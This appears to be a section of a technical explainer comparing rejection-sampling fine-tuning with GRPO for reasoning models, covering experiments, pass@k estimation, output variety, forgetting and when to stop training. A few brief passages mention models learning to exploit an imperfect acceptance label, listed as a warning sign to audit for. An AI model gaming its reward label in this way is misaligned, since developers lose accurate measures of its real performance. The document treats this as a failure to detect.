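The task was to take a range of integers, apply several filters and transformations, and report a result such as the median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. There were three prompt sets:

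- Easy had 100 prompts that the model solved at least six times in eight.
- Mixed had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard prompts.
- Curated had the 73 prompts from Mixed that the model solved between one and seven times in eight.

For RFT, the starting model generated 192 responses per prompt in a single round, and training made several passes over all the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps, generating eight new responses to each of eight prompts at every step. To avoid making RFT a weak baseline, Chaudhry tuned it over 27 trials but used a single recipe from earlier work for GRPO. Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and the criterion for success before training. The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems with greedy decoding, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 67.3%.

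| Prompt set | RFT | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |
| Curated, with three rounds of RFT | 70.1% | 77.8% | 7.7 |

Only the 10.9-point comparison was part of the registered plan. Chaudhry added the other three after seeing test results.

RFT scored 2.7 points lower with curated prompts than with the full Mixed set, although Chaudhry had predicted that curation would recover most of GRPO's lead. Running the same model on a different machine changed scores by up to 2.3 points, so the drop doesn't show that curation is harmful.

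Curation changed which prompts RFT used but not how many examples each one supplied, so easy prompts still dominated. Hard prompts made up 34% of the Mixed set's prompts but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 accepted responses (7.5%). GRPO's gains were largest on hard problems. On the hard third of the test, the starting model scored 29.0%, the three RFT versions scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO versions scored between 40.7% and 58.0%. Limiting the number of accepted responses per prompt might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not test this.

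Three rounds of RFT, each sampling from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. The gain is not purely an effect of fresher samples, because the repeated version also took more training steps and used more accepted responses. It is also close to the variation between machines.

RFT did raise accuracy when Chaudhry sampled responses instead of using greedy decoding, from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%. However, a GRPO control that rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%, so much of RFT's gain may have come from the model learning to finish and format its answers. Without this control reward, GRPO reached 70.1% to 77.1%, but it did not help the model solve problems it could not already solve. With 64 attempts, the starting model solved 98.0% of a 100-problem subset, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%.

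GRPO's responses were longer than RFT's, so more of them hit the token limit and counted as wrong. GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every cut-off RFT response counted as correct and every cut-off GRPO response as wrong. On a harder set of problems, with larger ranges and more steps, the limit cut off so many GRPO responses that the comparison is inconclusive.

The experiment covers one synthetic task, one model and at most 100 training prompts. GRPO also drew more samples than RFT on the Curated set (19,200 against 14,016), although both drew the same number on the other two sets. Chaudhry concludes only that GRPO beats this version of RFT at this budget, not filtered fine-tuning in general.

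### Two other tests from 2026

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to read between two and five programs and pick the correct one. They compared GRPO with RAFT, which does not penalise failures, and with DPO on a fixed dataset, which lacks fresh samples. RAFT trailed GRPO by about 12.6 points at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. DPO trailed by 23.3 points at the smallest size but only 6.7 at the largest. Removing fresh samples therefore hurt the smallest model more than removing penalties did, while the reverse was true for the largest. The smallest DPO model gave a readable answer only 43% of the time, which accounts for much of its deficit.

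RAFT's reward levelled off or declined in the larger models while GRPO's kept rising. But the gap almost disappeared on the test where the wrong programs were nearly right. There, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 65.2% with RAFT and 66.8% with GRPO. RAFT also used about a third as much compute per training step at that size.

This is the clearest case of a large gap despite fresh samples and 50,000 prompts. Two features of the task may have widened it. Random guessing succeeds 32% of the time, so many accepted responses could contain poor reasoning. GRPO also used a reward of −1 for answers in the wrong format and 0 for ordinary wrong answers, a distinction that RAFT can't use because it discards both.

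Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, conclude that negative feedback is essential. They trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems and tested them on five English benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6% | 20.1% | 37.3% |
| GRPO with negative advantages set to zero | 17.0% | 19.8% | 35.7% |
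| RAFT | 8.7% | 19.0% | 36.0% |

Without penalties for failures, the smallest model's responses became very short and its reward fell within 20 steps, leaving it below its starting score of 19.8%. The two larger models lost at most 1.6 points, which is weak support for calling penalties essential.

The reward, which gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, may also have caused some of the collapse. The researchers' version of RAFT kept the highest-scoring of eight responses to each prompt, so if all eight were wrong, it could train on a wrong answer in the right format. GRPO without penalties has a similar weakness. If all eight responses are wrong and four have the right format, those four get an advantage of +1, the same as correct answers get when half the group is correct. A weak model produces many such groups. The experiment therefore tests positive-only training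 with a reward that can mark wrong answers as desirable, and a rule that accepted only correct answers might have avoided the collapse.

### Why fresh samples matter

The experiments differ in how often the model wrote new samples, how many prompts it had, and how well it did at the start.

| Experiment | New samples | Prompts | Accuracy before training | Points behind training on both outcomes |
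|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen 7B with RAFT++ | Every iteration | 860,000 | 23.6% | 0.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, 7B | Every iteration | 17,000 | 31.6% | 1.2 (GRPO), 2.9 (DAPO) |
| Chen and colleagues, 32B | Every iteration | 17,000 | 29.6% | 7.1 (DAPO) |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen on puzzles | Every iteration | – | 1.5% | 17.8 (DAPO) |
| Chaudhry, three rounds | Three times | 73 | 67.3% | 7.7 |
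| Chaudhry, one round | Once | 73 to 100 | 67.3% | 8.4 to 10.9 |

With completely fresh samples, penalising failures changes less than one might expect. By the zero-gradient argument given earlier, subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(s(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta$$

Here $s(y)$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $p_\theta$ is the pass rate. Setting $b=0$ trains on successes only, $b=1$ trains on failures only, and $b=p_\theta$ trains on both, as GRPO does apart from its weighting of prompts. In the pen problem, the first word is "Divide" with probability 0.3 or "Four" with probability 0.2, which are both right, or "Multiply" with probability 0.5, which is wrong. All three values of $b$ change the logits of these words by +0.15, +0.10 and −0.25 on average. *On-Policy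 Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses this similarity to simplify GRPO into ordinary fine-tuning on fresh responses that are both correct and short.

The equality no longer holds once the model has changed and the samples have not. Further passes over the same accepted responses also reduce variety, as described earlier. Chaudhry's RFT made four passes over the accepted responses on the Mixed set and eight on the Easy set. GRPO used each prompt about 24 times on those sets, but with new responses each time. In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, the first 100 iterations used only about an eighth of the prompts, so the model had little chance to memorise particular answers.

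Fresh samples also let the training set change as the model improves, since hard prompts then yield more successes and prompts the model has mastered stop affecting GRPO. In Chaudhry's Mixed runs, every sample had the same outcome in 26–29% of groups during the first 25 steps. By the final 25 steps, that share had risen to 61–70%. RFT sampled only once, so its training set kept the proportions it started with.

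### Why the starting pass rate matters

The constant $b$ changes the noise in the update but not its average. Training only on successes uses a share $p$ of the samples, and training only on failures uses the remaining $1-p$. If the gradients for successes and failures are similar in size, training on the rarer outcome gives a less noisy update with the same average.

This fits much of the evidence. Qwen succeeded on 1.5% of the logic puzzles, so failures outnumbered successes by about 66 to 1, and training on failures alone made no progress. Llama succeeded on about a third of the mathematics problems, so failures outnumbered successes by about two to one, and training on successes worked about as well as training on failures. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.8, successes outnumber failures by four to one, and failures become the cleaner signal.

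Positive-only training may slow as a model improves because fewer failures are left to filter out. At a pass rate of 0.8, four samples all succeed 41% of the time. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, but positive-only training still raises the probability of all four responses, as in the loop without selection described earlier. Zhu and colleagues likewise point out that training on failures stops changing a model's responses to a prompt once the model no longer gets it wrong.

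The argument is idealised. Real runs make several updates per batch, clip some of them and use optimisers that rescale gradients, so the average updates are not exactly equal. The argument also does not predict the size of any gap, and noise alone seems unlikely to account for the 12.6-point gap in *Aletheia*.

### What remains confounded

At least five differences between GRPO and repeated RFT could contribute to Chaudhry's remaining 7.7-point gap. GRPO learned from failures, compared responses within a group, refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, used a learning rate five times as high, and drew more samples. The comparison lacks a GRPO run on the same 73 prompts with the failures' weights set to zero. If that run matched full GRPO, something other than penalties would explain the gap.

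The effect of model size is also hard to separate from other factors. Chen and colleagues found that the gap grew with model size, while Carrino and colleagues found that it was largest in the smallest model. In *Aletheia*, it stayed constant. These experiments used different tasks, rewards and versions of positive-only training. They also stopped training at different points, which matters because RAFT++ would have looked better than GRPO in a shorter run.

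Nearly all these experiments checked responses against known answers. User ratings or a model judge would mislabel some good responses as failures, so penalising failures could help less or even make results worse.

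## Measuring a run and deciding when to stop

No single number shows whether another round will help. The acceptance rate can rise while a model learns to exploit the label, and accuracy can rise while the model stops producing solutions that later rounds need. A developer should therefore record several measurements each round, and record the same measurements for the starting model using the same prompts and sampling settings.

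| Measurement | How to take it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | Average share of correct responses on held-out prompts | How often a single attempt succeeds |
| Pass@k | Several times k samples per held-out prompt | Whether the model can still find rare correct answers |
| Entropy and variety | Token entropy, plus differences between correct responses | Whether the model is narrowing or only making fewer errors |
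| Distance from the starting model | KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts | How far training has moved the model |
| Accepted responses by difficulty | Group prompts by the starting model's pass rate, and keep the groups fixed | Whether easy prompts dominate the training set |
| Label precision | Blind audit of accepted responses | How many accepted responses are really good |
| Unrelated tasks | A few fixed benchmarks | Whether the model is forgetting other abilities |

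In a blind audit, a person or a stricter program grades responses without seeing their original labels or which round they came from. Including some rejected responses stops the auditor from assuming that everything passed. The audit should also cover each difficulty group separately. In the earlier 100-prompt example with an imperfect label and equal sampling, most of the accepted responses to hard prompts are bad, but they make up only 3% of the accepted set, so a random audit of 100 responses would include about three of them.

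### Estimating pass@k

The formula $1-(1-p)^k$ gives the correct pass@k when $p$ is the true pass rate, but using an estimated rate makes the result too low on average. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so its true pass@2 is 0.75. Two samples contain zero, one or two correct answers with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The formula gives 0, 0.75 or 1 in these cases, for an average of 0.625.

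Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use an estimator without this bias. They draw $n\ge k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of $k$ samples includes at least one of them:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 samples are correct and $k=4$. Of the 1,820 possible sets of four samples, 495 contain only wrong answers. The estimate is $1-495/1820=0.728$, while the simple formula gives 0.684. The developer then averages the estimates over all problems.

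If $n$ equals $k$, each problem's estimate can only be 0 or 1, so it is very noisy. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing at least $2k$ to $4k$ samples.

The best sampling temperature also depends on $k$. For a 679-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues got the highest pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the highest pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, so a large set of them is more likely to include a success. If pass@k falls at one temperature after training, the model may still be able to produce the solutions at a higher temperature.

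### When pass@1 and pass@16 disagree

Suppose a round has the following effect on 100 held-out prompts.

| Prompts | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 80% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 medium | 20% | 30% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| 20 hard | 2% | 0.5% | 27.6% | 7.7% |
| All 100 | 46.4% | 56.6% | 84.7% | 81.4% |

The easy prompts account for 7.5 points of the 10.2-point gain in pass@1, but they can't raise overall pass@16 because their pass@16 is already near 100%. The decline on hard prompts lowers overall pass@1 by only 0.3 points but overall pass@16 by 4.0 points.

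Before acting on the fall in pass@16, the developer should check that it isn't noise. With 16 samples per prompt, its standard error is about 2.5 points, nearly as large as the fall. Taking 64 samples per prompt reduces the standard error to about 1.1 points. Both figures apply to these 100 prompts, and a different set of prompts would add variation.

If the fall is real, its importance depends on how the new model is used. Users who see one answer are better off with it. But if the next round draws 16 samples per prompt, pass@16 on the training prompts is the share of them that will supply at least one correct response. If the training prompts resemble these, the expected number of hard prompts with a correct response falls from 5.5 to 1.5 out of 20. The developer could draw more samples for hard prompts, or keep using the correct responses that the earlier model generated for them.

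A high pass@16 helps users only if something can pick out the correct answer. Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per programming problem from a fine-tuned version of Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. The model solved 77.5% of problems when they used unit tests to choose the answer, but 44.5% when they chose the sample with the highest average token log-probability. With one sample per problem, it solved 37.7%.

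### What pass@k does not measure

Guessing can inflate pass@k. Random guessing on a question with four options gives a pass@16 of 99%, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out pure multiple-choice tests. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of $k$ between 2 and 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

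*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure than Pass@K that counts a correct answer only if a model judge also approves the reasoning. The extra check adds little when most answers are right. In the audit in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), the average gap between Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K fell from 19.7 points for one generation of models to 4.1 for the next.

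Even with a perfect check of the reasoning, pass@k depends only on how often the model succeeds. In the pen problem, one model might divide twelve by three in every correct solution, while another might sometimes count groups of three instead. If both succeed half the time, they have the same pass@k at every $k$.

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, found a difference of this kind between RFT and GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 school mathematics problems that it solved in one to seven of eight attempts. For RFT, they kept the shortest correct response out of eight for each problem. The table gives averages over three runs.

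| Measurement on GSM8K | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy (nats) | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Change in distinct answers per problem | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| Pass@1 after training | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| Pass@8 after training | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| Pass@32 after training | 97.2% | 96.9% |

Variety rose under RFT and fell under GRPO in every run, but pass@8 and pass@32 showed no clear difference. The test could have missed a difference of two or three points in either metric.

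A method can produce more distinct answers by making more kinds of mistakes, so Rath and colleagues also compared only the correct responses. Using two runs per method, they measured the share of three-word sequences that were unique among the correct responses to each problem. The share was 0.512 for RFT and 0.436 for GRPO, and cutting the responses to equal length barely changed the gap.

The result seems to conflict with the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, in which RAFT++ lost entropy faster than GRPO. One possible reason is that Rath and colleagues sampled from the full distribution and made a single pass over the prompts, both of which help preserve entropy. Their RFT model kept its variety, but its pass@1 on GSM8K ended 0.8 to 1.9 points below the starting model's, so more variety doesn't necessarily mean a run went well.

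Comparison with the starting model also showed that GRPO's lead over RFT on harder problems came from RFT getting worse rather than GRPO improving. On the two hardest levels of MATH-500, GRPO had a higher pass@1 than RFT but was statistically indistinguishable from the starting model. RFT was 3 to 3.5 points below the starting model at $k=1$, 2 and 4, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the loss.

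### Variety under supervised fine-tuning

Besides entropy, a developer can measure variety by the collision probability, $C(P)=\sum_i P_i^2$, which is the chance that two independent samples are identical. In the four-response example, perfect filtering doubles it from 0.36 to 0.72, so some rise is expected.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove that the gap in collision probability between a target $P$ and a policy $Q$ has a limit:

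$$|C(P)-C(Q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)}$$

Under the bound, a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a gap of at most 0.1. At 1 nat or more, the bound is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. In experiments, four small language models became about as varied as the human survey answers they trained on. On programming problems, fine-tuning moved models towards the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it. Likelihood training therefore doesn't have to make a model too narrow. In positive-only training, however, the target is the accepted set, so the model also learns any lack of variety in that set.

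The source of the training data affected how varied a model's responses were in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Karouzos and colleagues compared versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models, by how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning. After supervised fine-tuning on reasoning from two teacher models, the average difference was 62% lower than in the base model. After further fine-tuning on data from a wider range of sources, it was only 38% lower than in the base model.

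Karouzos and colleagues then separated the variety lost through fewer errors from the variety lost among correct responses. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, 83.4% of the drop in variety remained when they counted only correct responses. On the MBPP programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the drop came from fewer errors. The measure also has to reflect meaning as well as wording, because on creative-writing prompts one model's stories became more varied in wording but much more alike in content.

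Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested several losses meant to preserve variety:

- **Focal loss** gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. At a common setting ($\gamma=2$), a token with probability 0.9 gets 3% of its usual gradient and one with probability 0.5 gets 60%.
- **GEM** computes the likelihood loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. For example, sharpening can turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.88. The loss then becomes small before the model's actual probabilities become extreme.
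- **TOFU**, their own method, combines focal loss's weights with GEM's sharpening.
- **λ-PR** ignores tokens whose probability is already above a threshold and adjusts the weights of the rest.

The table shows results for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on short open-ended prompts. Overlap measures shared words and phrases between responses on a scale of 0 to 100, and a model judge scored quality from 0 to 5.

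| Training | Overlap | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Likelihood | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 2.9 | 2.0 |

TOFU removed most of the added overlap and slightly reduced quality, while λ-PR made the responses varied but poor. In mathematics, TOFU made a model more likely to find a correct answer over several attempts, but sometimes greatly lowered its average success rate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, the chance of finding a correct answer over several attempts rose from 81.7% with likelihood training to 88.0% with TOFU, while the average success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. This trade-off would suit a model that will generate samples for another round better than one that will serve users.

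*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) instead adds an entropy bonus at selected tokens. This raised average mathematics scores after subsequent reinforcement learning by 2.06 points for one model and 1.20 for another.

Changing the sampling is a safer first step than changing the loss. Klypa and Cherednichenko trained on existing datasets, so it is unclear how well these losses would work on a model's own accepted responses. Focal loss and TOFU also put more weight on unlikely tokens, which could increase the harm from mislabelled responses.

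A model's uncertainty can be a poor measure of variety after fine-tuning. *No Model Required* (2026) reports on a score of how improbable each text in a fixed set was under a model. After one fine-tuning step, the spread of these scores shrank by a factor of 9 to 11, so they barely distinguished one text from another. The main visible symptom of collapse was repeated phrases, which a developer can count in the text.

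### Forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points across the models tested. For example, a model may solve a mathematics problem but ignore an instruction to answer in lower case.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that GRPO preserved a model's other abilities much better than fine-tuning on outside demonstrations. To find out why, they tested a form of positive-only training that continually samples from the current model and trains only on the correct answers. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO on science questions. A preference loss that penalised failures but used fixed data caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. Fresh samples, rather than penalties for failures, therefore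 protected the model's other abilities.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the samples have to be fresh or only have to come from the same model. They compared training on correct responses written beforehand by the starting model with training on correct responses from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

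| Model and training task | Own responses, drawn once | Larger model's responses | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

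Fine-tuning on the model's own responses caused less forgetting in only three of the six cases. But when the researchers drew new samples at the start of every epoch, two Qwen models became at least about as accurate as when fine-tuned on the larger model's responses, with little or no forgetting. Repeated rounds can therefore be safer than one long round on a fixed set.

Later work shows that the training settings explain much of the forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on outside demonstrations of tool use. A lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced accuracy on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's other abilities. They also repeated a general-knowledge experiment from *Retaining by Doing* with Llama-3.1-8B. With better settings, ordinary fine-tuning matched GRPO's accuracy on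 the new task and caused almost no forgetting.

Fresh samples still helped on one of Joshi and colleagues' three main tasks. With forgetting limited to at most three points, ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.3 points on bar-exam questions, and token-level self-distillation on fresh samples gained 18.5. The two methods were about equal on science questions and tool use. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports less forgetting with self-distillation than with fine-tuning on a fixed set of successful responses from the same teacher.

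A developer can also protect old abilities by mixing in examples of them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence. Before each new task, the latest model answered some old prompts, and the researchers added its highest-scoring answers to the next training set. Adding only 1% as many of these answers as new-task examples reduced the average drop in performance on earlier tasks from 13.9 points to 2.3. The drop was 4.3 points when they replayed the original reference answers, and larger still when they replayed the model's low-scoring answers. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also reports that self-generated text reduces forgetting, mostly in very small models.

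A small test suite can be enough to measure forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as all nine categories. They picked the three benchmarks using the science task, and the same three also worked for the other two tasks. Training loss and the size of the change in the model's weights were not useful warning signs of forgetting.

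The KL divergence from the starting model may give some warning of forgetting. A developer can estimate it by sampling responses from the starting model and averaging how much their log-probability falls under the trained model. A response that goes from −120 to −126 contributes 6 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. The distance also grows when training removes bad responses, so it can't replace testing on other tasks.

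### Deciding what to do next

An earlier round is sometimes better to keep than the latest one. Joshi and colleagues suggest scoring each round by adding its gain on the new task to its change on other tasks, or choosing the round with the largest gain within a fixed limit on forgetting. If round two gains 8 points and loses 1 elsewhere, while round three gains 9 and loses 4, round two is better by the first rule (7 against 5).

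Choosing the best of several rounds also favours lucky scores. If ten rounds are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.5 points better than it is. The developer therefore needs a separate test set to measure the final result.

The warning signs below have no standard thresholds. Before acting on a change, the developer should check that it is larger than its standard error and, ideally, that it appears in a repeated run.

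| Warning sign | Likely causes | Check that separates them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 rises but pass@k falls | Lost solutions, too low a sampling temperature, or noise | Draw at least 4k samples, then repeat at a higher temperature | Continue if pass@k recovers. Otherwise **change the data** by capping easy prompts and sampling hard ones more |
| Acceptance rises but held-out accuracy does not | Exploited label or memorised prompts | Audit accepted responses to new prompts | **Change the data**: correct the label and remove exploits if precision has fallen, or add new prompts if it has not |
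| Entropy falls | Fewer errors or narrower correct answers | Measure variety among correct responses only | **Continue** if that variety is stable. Otherwise use fresh samples once each, or a wider upper clipping limit |
| Variety keeps falling despite fresh samples | Missing penalties for failures or too few varied successes | From one checkpoint, compare short runs with and without penalties | **Add negative examples** if they improve pass@k and the label rarely rejects good responses. Otherwise find more varied successes |
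| One serious kind of failure persists | Accepted examples contain it, or training barely affects it because it is rare | Search the accepted set for it | **Change the data** if it is there. Otherwise **add negative examples** of that failure |
| Other abilities decline | Too high a learning rate or old samples | Repeat the round with a lower rate, then separately with fresh samples | Keep whichever change works and replay good answers to old prompts. **Stop** at the last good round if neither does |
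| Hard prompts yield no accepted responses | Faulty reference answers or problems beyond the model | Inspect some by hand and try a stronger model | **Change the data**: correct the answers, use the stronger model's successes, or set the prompts aside |
| All scores are flat for two rounds | Exhausted prompts or a limit of the method | Run one round on new prompts of medium difficulty | **Continue** with new prompts if scores rise. Otherwise **stop**, or **add negative examples** if a short trial helps |
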